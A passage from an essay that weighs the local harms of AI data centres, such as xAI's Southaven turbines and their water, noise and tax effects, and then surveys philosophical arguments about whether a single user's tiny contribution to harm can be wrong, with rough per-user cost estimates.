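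xAI is now shutting the temporary turbines down. Hackett (2026), in *Satellite Imagery Shows Impact of Turbine-Based Pollution From xAI’s Memphis Data Centers*, quotes a New York Times report that the company must retire them by July 2027 and that Southaven's mayor expected only a dozen to be active by the end of December. The state regulator still sees no violation. It also expects the permanent turbines to stay within air-quality standards, according to Stribling, in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven despite resident concerns*. By xAI's own figures, though, they could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year (Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*).

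The first Memphis site seems to have done much less damage. In The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens in*, University of Memphis researchers modelled the emissions that xAI reported and found that fine particles nearby would rise by about 1%. Satellite data showed no significant change. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), an article in TIME, reports that University of Tennessee researchers found a 3% rise in average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis, but a 79% rise in peaks close to the site. Both findings can be correct, since the first team looked mainly at particles and the second at short peaks in nitrogen dioxide.

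Even a 1% rise matters more where the air is already bad. Stephenson (2026), in *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed to unsafe air pollution*, reports readings from sensors at three homes in and around South Memphis from November 2025 to March 2026. Average levels of fine particles were above the federal annual standard of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and above 15 in one neighbourhood. The county health department objects that these cheap sensors do not meet regulatory standards, though the researchers had checked them against approved monitors for a month. The readings don't show where the pollution came from, and the area also has a refinery, factories and power stations.

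### How researchers estimate deaths

Nobody can point to a particular person whom a data centre's exhaust killed. Researchers estimate deaths by modelling how the pollution spreads and reacts in the air, and then applying the results of long-term studies that compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. For small changes the calculation is roughly

extra deaths per year = people exposed × yearly death rate × extra risk per microgram × added micrograms per cubic metre

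Suppose exhaust adds 0.05 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre to the air that a million people breathe. If 0.9% of them die each year and each extra microgram raises that risk by 0.6%, the exhaust causes about 2.7 deaths a year (1,000,000 × 0.009 × 0.006 × 0.05). Economists then assign each death a standard value, usually around $10 million, based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in their own risk of dying.

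Qiang and colleagues use a model of this kind to estimate that the Southaven turbines cause 4.4 deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Using a more recent health study raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths. If emissions are as high as Gauld and colleagues measured, either estimate would be four times higher, so the plausible range is about 4 to 34 deaths a year. These figures cover only the particles that form from NOx over several hours. They leave out the soot that the turbines emit directly, ozone, and the effects of nitrogen dioxide itself, such as childhood asthma.

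Because the particles take time to form, only half of the estimated deaths are within 150 km of the turbines, and 18% are in Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines. People in southern Memphis breathe the most nitrogen dioxide, but the $49 million figure doesn't include its effects on their health.

The turbines' location also affects who would gain from cleaner equipment. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to new turbines would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times the equipment's cost over 30 years. The cost would exceed the value of the prevented damage over a single temporary stay, or if Mississippi counted only the damage to its own residents.

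Southaven's estimated health damage per unit of electricity is less unusual than the satellite images suggest. The turbines generate roughly 5 terawatt-hours a year, so $49 million in damage comes to about 1 cent per kWh, or 4 cents with the higher emissions. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses estimates of 0.4 to 1.7 cents per kWh for ordinary American grids, though those cover more pollutants. Southaven's turbines also release their exhaust in one place, rather than across many as grid power does.

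The economist Nicholas Muller estimates that data centres caused $25 billion of damage nationally in 2025, according to Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues. That is 10 cents for each kWh they used. If air pollution accounts for only a cent or two of that, most of the damage must be climate damage.

Backup diesel generators are far more common than on-site turbines. They emit a lot of NOx for each unit of power but seldom run. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), concluded in its 2024 report *Data Centers in Virginia* that the generators run very little and that existing rules largely prevent harm. But *The Unpaid Toll*, published the same year by Han, Wu and colleagues, estimated the health costs at $220 million to $300 million a year, assuming that Virginia's generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow. The estimate depends heavily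 on that assumption. In 2026 the state regulator, Virginia DEQ, was running air sensors near data centres with permits, which should give a better idea of what neighbours breathe.

### Water

Water that a data centre evaporates for cooling is lost to the local supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres on site in 2023. The country withdraws that much from rivers, lakes and wells in less than an hour and a half, so national totals, like figures for water per prompt, make the problem look trivial.

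Data centres can still cause serious problems for a town with a small water supply. In The Dalles, a city in the dry eastern part of Oregon's Columbia Gorge, Google's data centres used about 1.3 billion litres in 2021, more than a quarter of the water the city supplied. Residents learned this only after the city had gone to court to keep the figure from a newspaper. JLARC found that most of Virginia's data centres use no more water than a large office building, but that a few use far more.

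Google planned a data centre in Santiago, Chile, that could have drawn 169 litres of water a second during a drought that had lasted more than a decade. An environmental court partly revoked its permit in February 2024 because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google later said it would start over with an air-cooled design. Air cooling protects the aquifer but generally needs more electricity, which moves some of the burden to the places that generate the power.

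Forecasts of water use can also be wrong. A Microsoft data centre in the Dutch province of North Holland used 84 million litres of drinking water in 2021, after residents had heard estimates of 12 to 20 million. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, note that figures for individual sites are often unavailable, which leaves residents to debate a proposal without them.

### Noise and land

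Cooling fans and generators make a constant hum, and turbines can sound like a jet engine. In CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*, people in Southaven describe migraines and ringing ears, and the mayor suggests that they consider selling their homes. The NAACP's complaint describes a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs to sleep. These are residents' accounts, not sound measurements. JLARC judged that noise from Virginia's data centres is generally too quiet to damage hearing, but lost sleep is still a harm. JLARC also found that about a third of the state's data centres are near homes, and called buildings on this scale largely incompatible with housing.

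Data centres' land use is a local problem rather than a national one. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, occupies 2,250 acres of former farmland and should eventually need more than 2 gigawatts, which works out at roughly 1,000 acres per gigawatt. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues count 430 gigawatts of American data centres that companies say will be running by the end of 2030, far more than they are expected to build. At Hyperion's density, all of them would cover about 0.05% of American farmland. But neighbours can face years of construction. *Early data show the air around Meta’s Louisiana data center is above EPA limits* (Hawkins, 2026) reports preliminary readings from community monitors which suggest that construction is already affecting the air in nearby Holly Ridge.

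### Tax revenue and jobs

Data centres bring a lot of money to some of the places that host them. JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, including indirect benefits to suppliers and shops. Most of that comes from construction. A typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens. Alvarez and colleagues find that data centres create measurable local economic activity and raise local electricity prices, in a 2026 working paper cited by Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues.

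The larger long-term benefit is tax revenue. In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. A county at the upper end can use the money to fund schools or cut the tax on homes, while data centres add no pupils to the schools and little traffic to the roads. People who refuse to use AI out of concern for host communities should consider this benefit, which reaches residents who may never use AI.

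States often give up tax revenue to attract data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year. JLARC estimated that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it forgoes. The jobs might still justify the exemption, but the state has to spend less elsewhere or tax someone else to fund it. Counties receive much of the property tax, so a project can be good for its county and bad for the state budget. That revenue benefits the whole county, including residents who live too far away to hear the noise.

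### Who lives near data centres

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that companies do not systematically choose poorer or less white places for data centres in the United States. They used a dataset of 5,105 sites to compare census tracts (small areas, usually of a few thousand people) that have or will have a data centre with tracts that don't. They were testing a claim critics often make, that data centres are a case of environmental injustice, meaning that polluting facilities end up disproportionately in poor or non-white neighbourhoods.

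Tracts where data centres opened in 2024 and 2025 were richer than others, with an average median income of about $113,000 compared with $86,000 elsewhere, and a poverty rate of 9% compared with 14%. The evidence on race is more mixed. Tracts that gained data centres between 2010 and 2023 were less white than others, averaging 50% non-Hispanic white compared with 58%, but tracts with sites planned for 2026 to 2030 average 60%, compared with 58% elsewhere.

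These results undermine the claim that companies usually build data centres in poor neighbourhoods. They do not show who breathes the exhaust, as Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues acknowledge. A data centre's power may come from a plant in another tract or state. Averages over tracts also count a small server building the same as a gigawatt campus, and a national average can't rule out harm at a particular site. In the Southaven hotspot, 76% of residents are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. On the Tennessee side, 93% are Black.

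The way officials reach a decision can also be unjust. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February 2026 to oppose the permanent turbines, but the Mississippi board approved them unanimously. Most people in the hotspot live in Tennessee, so they could not vote for Mississippi's government, which authorised the temporary turbines. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues raise a related worry about rural areas. Planned sites are in tracts with less than a fifth of the population density of other tracts, and small rural governments probably have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with a technology company. The guess about staffing is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it.

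### Which data centre answered the prompt

Chatbot users usually can't find out where their answers were computed. Companies send requests wherever they have suitable machines free, and they rent capacity from one another. OpenAI uses Microsoft's and Oracle's data centres, for example, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's. Business customers can sometimes choose a region, but ordinary users can't.

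Users are connected to local harm even if they don't know which site handles their requests. If a company does a tenth of its computing at a site whose turbines lack pollution controls, then on average a tenth of each user's computing happens there. The case for refusing a company's service over local harm therefore depends on its sites overall. That case is very weak if most of them use little water, run on grid power and stand well away from homes, though the company's carbon emissions might still be a reason to refuse.

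Local burdens are therefore a weak argument for refusing every hosted AI service and a better one for avoiding particular companies. The clearest candidate is xAI, because the NAACP says in its complaint that Colossus 2 powers the company's chatbot, Grok. Grok's users therefore know more than most about where their answers come from. Even so, each user accounts for little health damage. If each kWh causes 1 to 4 cents of damage, the annual total is 2 to 9 cents for a light chat user and roughly $10 to $40 for a professional who runs agents all day.

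The stronger objection to xAI is about its conduct. Turbines without SCR produced about 98% of the fleet's NOx, so the company could have prevented nearly all of that pollution and still run the same computers, but it chose to start sooner. A company that waited for a grid connection or fitted the controls would have harmed its neighbours much less while providing the same service, and customers who switch to such a company reward that choice.

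Companies are difficult to compare. Google's record includes The Dalles and Meta's includes Holly Ridge, and a company with no known problems may have had less scrutiny, since almost nobody had measured the air around a data centre before Southaven. Records also change. If xAI retires its temporary turbines on schedule, people who avoid Grok because of air pollution in Memphis will have much less reason to do so after July 2027, although those who object to the company's conduct may see no reason to go back.

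## Whether a very small contribution to harm can be wrong

Even if every prompt ran on turbines like those in Southaven, a light chat user would account for less than ten cents' worth of health damage a year. Some philosophers think that nobody has a duty to avoid a contribution that small, however serious the total harm is. Their argument, known as the inefficacy objection, is that the harm would be just as bad without the contribution, and an act can't be wrong because of a harm it doesn't change.

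The best-known version of the argument is in *It's Not My Fault*, where Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagines taking a gas-guzzling SUV for a Sunday drive purely for fun. He argues that global warming is so large that it would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He surveys the moral principles that might condemn the drive and finds none that gives individuals an obligation to cut their emissions. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide a mile, a 25-mile drive emits 10 kg, more than ten times what a light chat user accounts for in a year, so if the drive is excused because its contribution is so small, the chatting is too.

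Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion is only about obligation. *It's Not My Fault* allows that it may be morally better not to waste fuel, and that people who avoid wasting it deserve praise. In a later paper with Ewan Kingston, quoted in Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’* (2018), he repeats that it "may well be optimal or virtuous to refrain". Someone could therefore accept the objection and still admire people who refuse to use AI. But Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that if the drive changes nothing, it is hard to see how anyone has any climate-related reason to give it up, let alone an obligation.

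### Parfit's torturers

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argued that people often reason badly about small contributions. In the first version of his most famous example, as summarised by the writer Sanchez, a thousand torturers each turn a switch that puts a different victim in agony. In the second, each torturer's switch sends a tiny extra current through all thousand victims. No victim can feel what any one torturer adds, yet each ends up in the same agony as in the first version. Parfit thought the second group acted just as wrongly as the first. He wrote, in a line quoted by the New Statesman, that since no torturer makes a noticeable difference, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do".

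Parfit later changed his mind about that explanation. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine" and said that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had accepted his verdict but found his arguments for it highly questionable, including the argument that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

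In the example, a torturer who walks away reduces the current, but a person who stops using a hosted AI service while chips are scarce is likely to be replaced by another user. Most prompts also have some use, whereas the torturers only cause pain.

Parfit also rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each member of a group is responsible for an equal part of what the group causes. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. On this view, the fifth person is responsible for saving five lives, so they should stay and help even if they could save somebody else instead. The common practice of blaming AI users for an attributed footprint has the same defect, because that footprint doesn't depend on how much the user's choice changed.

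Parfit (1981) argued against ignoring very small chances, using the example of voting. On one estimate, a voter in an American presidential election has a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding the result. Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth an average of $10 to each of 300 million Americans. The total benefit would be $3 billion, so one vote would have an expected benefit of $30, even though it would almost certainly not change the result.

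### Buying the 25th chicken

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applies this reasoning to shopping. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate whenever 25 have sold. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more:

expected effect = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect of buying a chicken. If the butcher ordered 100 at a time, the chance of a purchase triggering an order would fall to 1 in 100, but the order would rise to 100 birds. Kagan concludes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, people should not buy the chicken, even though most purchases have no effect.

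He then corrects one detail. The effect of a purchase depends on how many people buy a chicken that day, not on the customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy one, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so none of the 67 purchases made a difference. If exactly 50 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the second crate by staying away. For a customer with no special information, there is a 1-in-25 chance that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken.

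Data-centre companies also add capacity in blocks, though much larger ones. If a company builds a 100-megawatt site each time demand grows by 100 megawatts, a professional who runs AI agents all day, and so needs about 250 watts of grid connection, has a 1-in-400,000 chance of causing the company to build another site. That person's expected effect is 1/400,000 of 100 megawatts, or 250 watts, the same as if the company could build one watt at a time. Bowman's claim that an individual's use has no effect on new construction is therefore very probably true of any particular person, even though the expected effect isn't zero.

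### Slack in the supply chain

Kagan's arithmetic assumes that the butcher orders in step with sales and that the customer can't tell how close the next order is. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes a business where neither assumption holds. Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. By Kagan's method, a buyer has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, so the expected effect of a purchase is one extra shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows that sales this month will almost certainly not total exactly 18,001, so the expected effect is close to zero.

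Few businesses waste as much as Richard's, but Budolfson replies that a little slack is enough if every stage reliably has some. Supermarkets and wholesalers throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and farmers barely react to a price change of a cent. He concludes that one purchase has an almost infinitesimal chance of affecting the number of animals.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell answer him in *Counting Your Chickens* (2022) with evidence about large numbers of purchases. Economists estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise only about 760,000 more, because the extra demand would raise the price and some other buyers would buy less. The effect of a million purchases is the sum of their individual effects, so at least one purchase must add 0.76 of a chicken or more. A million extra chickens in a week would mean fewer than three more at each supermarket. It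 would be strange if one purchase had almost no expected effect while an identical purchase, made after those few extra sales, had a large one.

Isaacs and colleagues' other argument starts from shoppers' uncertainty about total sales. Americans eat over nine billion chickens a year, and nobody knows the total to the nearest million. So even if actual production responds unevenly to sales, the production a shopper should expect rises fairly smoothly with them. Using plausible figures for that uncertainty, they calculate that buying one chicken raises expected production by at least 0.68 chickens.

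They also show that waste alone does not stop a purchase from affecting production. A shop that always orders a thousand chickens more than it expects to sell still orders one fewer when it expects to sell one fewer. If order changes get lost on the way up the supply chain, that weakens the effect of large groups of buyers too. Suppose only 10% of shops' order changes reach the wholesaler, and only 10% of the wholesaler's reach the farm. Each purchase would then have 1% of its full effect on average, even among a million purchases, but the evidence shows that a million purchases have a large effect.

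This reply seems right about chickens, but it depends on large changes in demand affecting production. Budolfson mentions a possible exception in a footnote about cattle. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to take every permit and raise as many animals as the permits allow. The number of permits then limits the herd, and a fall in demand for beef has little effect on its size. Computing is similar at present, because factories sell every AI chip they can make.

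For data centres, then, refusing probably has a tenth or less of the average effect during the shortage, and perhaps half of it afterwards. These fractions do not need to be reduced again for slack, because anything that weakens the effect of one refuser also weakens the effect of a million, and the fractions already allow for that.

Refusers also differ from Richard's customers, who know that the next threshold is thousands of sales away. In seven months, BloombergNEF revised its forecast for 2035 by the equivalent of 880 sites of 100 megawatts each. If professional forecasters are that uncertain, an ordinary user can't know that demand is safely between thresholds. But an employee who has seen the signed contracts for a particular site might know that it will open whatever users do. Kagan accepts exceptions like this. A shopper who somehow knew that exactly 66 other chickens would sell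 that day could buy the 67th without affecting any bird.

Budolfson uses the same argument to claim that turning off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power is produced. This is his least convincing example. A shop can keep unsold chickens for a while, but a grid stores very little electricity, so its operators have to match generation to demand from second to second. If people use one kilowatt-hour less, power plants generate roughly one less. So skipping a prompt saves electricity if nobody else takes up the computing, even if the company's building plans stay the same.

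### Harms without a threshold

Kagan's method needs a point at which one more act makes a difference, and some harms don't seem to have one. In his version of the torture example, a thousand people control one switch each, and the victim can't feel any difference between 777 switches and 778. Kagan argues that this can't be true of every switch. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in pain when they are all on. If every setting felt the same as the one before it, his answer would never change. At least one switch must therefore change how he feels, and each torturer risks turning that one.

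Nefsky has long disputed this argument. She argues that a small physical change need not change anything that matters morally. One person's emissions might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making the effects of flooding any worse. The line between harm and no harm may also be vague, like the line between a few grains of sand and a heap. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent philosophy paper, suggests that in such cases there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any causal role. Isaacs and colleagues reply that we can calculate the expected effect for each place where a vague line might reasonably be drawn. If the effect is substantial every time, the vagueness doesn't matter.

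How much this dispute matters for AI depends on the harm. Nobody living near a data centre could hear the fan of one extra server, so noise is close to Nefsky's kind of case. Higher bills are different, because losing even a cent is a real loss. Construction is also different, because a company either builds a site or doesn't.

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. Nefsky (2016) argues in *Featured Philosop-her* that a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton can rightly think of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory without believing that it will decide the election. On this account, an act helps if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, at the time of the act, the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way.

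By this test, refusing AI could help to limit construction once the chip shortage ends, because companies might then build less if enough people refused, and might not if too few did. The test is harder to meet during the shortage. If chip supply alone determines how much companies build, a lack of refusers isn't why construction continues.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that helping in this sense gives anyone a reason to act. If things will turn out the same either way, it is unclear why a person should care about having helped. The account also does not settle how strong the reason is. A light user and a professional who uses agents could both help by refusing, though the professional uses 500 times as much electricity. An account based on expected harm can explain why the professional has more reason to cut back.

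### The expected harm of a tonne of carbon dioxide

The philosopher John Broome argues in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024) that each person's emissions may do harm and "certainly do expected harm". He measures this harm using the social cost of carbon, economists' estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *The focus on emissions* (2023), he takes a figure of $185 a tonne from Resources for the Future. He also calculates, very roughly, that a tonne shortens people's lives by four hours between them. On these figures, the 560 tonnes a typical European emits in a lifetime cause over $100,000 of damage and the loss of about three months of life.

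Part of Broome's argument is that the atmosphere is so chaotic that a single Sunday drive will eventually lead to different storms in different places, killing some people and sparing others. Nefsky objects that such changes are as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so they cancel out. She is right, but the drive still has an expected harm that doesn't depend on chaos, because on average more carbon dioxide causes more warming and more damage.

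Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, argues that Broome's reasoning would condemn people for breathing, since every breath releases carbon dioxide. The obvious reply is that plants recently took that carbon out of the air, so breathing it out adds almost nothing overall. Bakshi says Broome can't give this reply because he cares only about whether an emission has expected harm. But Broome can give it, because returning this carbon to the air has an expected climate harm of about zero.

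A more serious objection, which Nefsky takes from Budolfson, is about timing. Suppose one drive pushes carbon dioxide past a dangerous level. Without it, other people's emissions would have done so a tiny fraction of a second later. This is a complete answer only if emissions never stop. If they do stop, avoiding a tonne today leaves less carbon dioxide in the air at the end. Nefsky accepts that a drive could matter if emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, though she thinks this very unlikely. But a small chance of crossing a threshold can still carry a substantial expected harm, for the same reason as in Kagan's example. And if damage rises steadily with warming, a drive can add to it without crossing a threshold.

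### One user's expected harm in dollars

These arguments make it possible to put a rough price on the expected harm from one person's use. For each kWh of electricity that data centres use, the estimate below adds up the costs of carbon damage, higher bills for other households and health damage.

The carbon estimate assumes 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, which is about what an efficient gas plant emits and slightly more than the American grid average of 0.34 kg. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 central estimate of the social cost of carbon is $190 a tonne, so the damage is 7.6 cents per kWh. A light user's 2.2 kWh a year therefore causes about 17 cents of climate damage.

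The MIT estimate for bills, about $40 per household, comes to $5.3 billion across some 132 million households, or about 2.8 cents for each of the 192 billion kWh that American data centres used in 2024. The same calculation with the 2025 estimates gives about 1 cent per kWh from Rana, Kaps and Netessine's figure and almost 4 cents from Kay and colleagues'. The estimate here uses 3 cents.

A calculation of cost per kilowatt-hour has to use costs and electricity from the same grids. Feng and You's figure of $5.13 billion, for example, covers only four grids. Dividing it by the electricity used by all American data centres gives 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is too low for those four.

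The estimate uses 1 cent per kWh for health, near the middle of the range for ordinary American grids, which brings the total to 11.6 cents. Carbon and health together make up 8.6 cents of this, close to the 10 cents implied by Muller's estimate of the damage from all American data centres.

The table applies these rates to the three users described earlier. The last two columns show how much harm each would prevent by refusing if other users took up half or nine-tenths of the freed computing.

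| User | Carbon | Other people's bills | Health | Total per year | Prevented at half the average effect | Prevented at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light chat (2.2 kWh) | $0.17 | $0.07 | $0.02 | $0.26 | $0.13 | $0.03 |
| Heavy chat (26 kWh) | $2.00 | $0.80 | $0.25 | $3 | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| Professional with agents (1,100 kWh) | $84 | $33 | $11 | $128 | $64 | $13 |

The professional's total could be anywhere from $46 to $255 because the estimate of electricity use is so uncertain. Training could roughly double the chat users' totals. The column for bills may be too high, since much of that money is a transfer to power-plant owners. Without that column, the totals fall to 19 cents for the light user and $95 for the professional.

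Broome thinks estimates of the social cost of carbon are probably much too low. They leave out the chance of a catastrophe and the suffering of animals, and they generally put a lower value on a death in a poor country than on one in a rich country. If the true cost were five times as high, the light user's climate damage would still be only 84 cents a year, but the professional's would be over $400, which is harder to dismiss.

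### How much a small harm should count

A light user's 7,300 prompts a year cause about 26 cents of expected harm, or one cent for every 280 prompts. If one of those prompts saves a minute for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, the 33 cents gained exceeds the harm from the whole year. The professional's $128 of expected harm a year is about 53 cents for each of 240 working days, so agents that save even a few minutes a day are worth more than the harm they cause.

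This comparison ignores the fact that the user gets the benefit while the harm falls on strangers. Most people think it worse to harm someone else than to give up a benefit of the same size. Broome treats this as a reason to cut emissions whether or not the benefits are greater overall. A user who counted harm to others ten times as heavily would value the harm from a year of light chat at $2.60 and from a day of agent work at about $5.30. The benefits of useful work would still easily exceed those amounts, but the benefits of a trivial agent task might not.

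Broome also compares emission cuts with other ways of doing good. By his figures, $10 given to a good malaria charity adds more than 500 hours to people's lives. Giving up AI agents for a year would save less than two hours of life through lower emissions, even if nobody else used the freed computing capacity. Someone who simply wants to do as much good as possible should therefore refuse AI only if they would give up almost nothing by doing so.

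Nefsky thinks that weighing acts one at a time gives the wrong answers. She describes Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, heats an indoor pool and flies constantly, and Ms Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives an hour to the woods for a hike. One of Green's drives can produce the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's. If the expected harm is large enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, Green's is wrong too, which seems too strict. If the expected harm is too small, none of Lavish's Sunday drives is wrong.

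Putting a price on the harm makes this less of a dilemma. A 100-mile round trip emits about 40 kg of CO2, which does roughly $8 of climate damage. A day's hiking is plausibly worth more than that to Green, and a drive that Lavish values as much may be acceptable too. But Lavish also drives to a shop down the street, and many trips like that are worth less than the damage they do.

Nefsky proposes that people should keep their emissions low enough over time, without having to justify each act. Hardly anyone would then have a duty to give up chatbots. The light user's 0.9 kg a year is a negligible part of the average American's 18 tonnes. The professional's 440 kg is more significant, but driving 1,100 fewer miles a year would make up for it.

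One person's expected harm is a reason to use AI less, but for a chat user it is a very weak one. Almost any real benefit outweighs it, so it can't support a universal duty to refuse. It still counts, because if 26 cents of harm counted for nothing, so would the $26 million of harm from a hundred million light users. The reason is decisive when the use has no benefit. For example, someone who notices a coding agent stuck in a loop at bedtime should stop it, because it could waste over a kilowatt-hour by morning and cause perhaps 15 cents of harm.

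## Complicity, integrity and the charge of inconsistency

Some refusers would object to using hosted AI even if the expected harm from their prompts were zero. They think the wrongness of a practice is itself a reason not to take part in it. People often think this way about other wrongs. For example, few would wear a coat they knew a slave had sewn, even if leaving it in the shop freed nobody.

### Whether a customer joins in

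The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a well-known account of this kind of responsibility in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned just as badly without any one crew, yet each crew seems to share responsibility for the fire. Kutz's Complicity Principle explains why. People who intentionally participate in a wrong that others do are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make", in a passage quoted by Lawford-Smith in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*

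Kutz takes participating to mean acting jointly. People act jointly when they have overlapping ideas of a shared goal and each does something meant to contribute to it. They don't have to want the goal. An airman who opposed the raid but flew because he feared a dishonourable discharge still took part.

Chatbot users don't fit this description, because someone who asks Gemini to fix a spreadsheet wants a working spreadsheet and isn't trying to help Google build data centres. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, concludes the same about shoppers. A woman who buys a dress wants to wear it, whereas the shop's employees are working together to sell clothes at a profit. Katz also denies that she joins a group of other customers, because she probably isn't thinking about them.

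Lawford-Smith agrees about shoppers and finds a further problem with Kutz's principle. Suppose Manu kicks picnickers' plates and spits in their salad to clear a park so that his workmates can play rugby there. Under the principle, the workmates seem accountable for this because Manu was acting in support of their game. By the same reasoning, if users did join in with an AI company, each might be accountable for whatever any site manager did on the company's behalf.

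Kutz treats environmental harms separately because they come from many people's uncoordinated actions. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, extends his approach to these harms and argues that consumers can be complicit in climate change through a weaker, "quasi-participatory" intention. But Hormio says complicity doesn't always deserve blame, and limits individuals' direct duty to the luxury emissions of fairly wealthy people. Hormio also judges a person's way of life rather than each purchase, and light chatbot use would barely affect that judgement. Kutz's principle applies much more clearly to the engineers and managers who plan a polluting site than to the people who use its computers.

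### Contributing without joining in

Katz thinks buyers can be complicit in wrongdoing even though they don't join in it. In Katz's example, Carla is thinking of buying a dress made by child slaves from a chain called Big Box. The chain would stop selling these dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought one, but a million people do. Carla's purchase makes no difference, but Katz argues it still contributes. Suppose 10,000 people each throw a rock at a man, and all the rocks hit him at once, when ten would have killed him. No single throw was necessary for his death, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody helped to kill him.

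On one test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without that act. Suppose a motion needs three votes and four people vote for it. Anna's vote and any two of the others were enough to pass it, and those two alone were not, so her vote was a cause even though the motion would have passed without it. Carla's purchase passes the same test when combined with any 9,999 others.

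By this test, people who use hosted AI contribute to the building of data centres, because nobody would build them without many users. This is true even during the chip shortage, when another customer would probably use any computing a refuser gave up.

Free users pay an AI company nothing, but they still add to its usage figures. This makes them different from the person Katz contrasts with Carla, who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind the shop and so gives Big Box nothing. That person doesn't appear in Big Box's sales figures. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), an essay by an academic who writes code, gives adding to usage figures as a main reason for refusing.

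Showing that somebody contributes doesn't show that they do anything seriously wrong. Katz uses a rule from the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, which in simplified form is

wrongness of complicity = badness of the main wrong × size of the contribution

Slavery is terrible, but Carla's contribution to it is so small that the product of the two is small too. Katz accepts that other reasons may therefore outweigh it. If Carla is short of money and an ethically made dress costs three times as much, she may do nothing wrong overall by buying the cheaper one for her daughter's first day at school.

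The rule's first factor requires somebody else to be doing wrong, and running a data centre isn't wrong in the way that slavery is. xAI's use of turbines without pollution controls is a good candidate for wrongdoing, and so is leaving households to pay for equipment that only a data centre needs. If a company does neither, its users may be complicit only in its carbon emissions, which nearly every business has. The second factor, the size of the contribution, largely repeats the expected harm already calculated, so a refuser can't count a light user's 26 cents a year as both harm and complicity.

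So anything that complicity adds must come from elsewhere. Katz suggests that knowingly contributing to a wrong can express disregard for its victims, even if they never find out. In another of Katz's examples, Felix goes to a festival attended by a politician who has passed unjust laws against a group that Felix's friend belongs to. Felix opposes the laws and his visit changes nothing, but his friend is hurt and could fairly say that staying away would have shown more care. A person with a friend in Southaven might avoid making joke pictures with Grok for the same reason. Katz calls this kind of disregard an offence rather than a clear moral wrong, which seems about right.

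Lawford-Smith finds customers complicit in more than one way, one of which depends on making a difference. If one purchase in a hundred triggers new production, a shopper can expect to be complicit in this way about once in every hundred purchases. Hardly any user of hosted AI will ever trigger a new data centre, so very few are complicit in this way. Customers can also be complicit by condoning a wrong or deliberately overlooking it, even if their purchase changes nothing. Lawford-Smith applies this to people who know about the wrong and lack a good reason to buy anyway, such as a tight budget. Someone who knows about xAI's turbines and picks Grok when another chatbot would do just as well might be an example. Lawford-Smith also attributes a larger contribution to customers than Katz does, partly because people buy the same things repeatedly, though both accept that any one purchase will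 probably make no difference.

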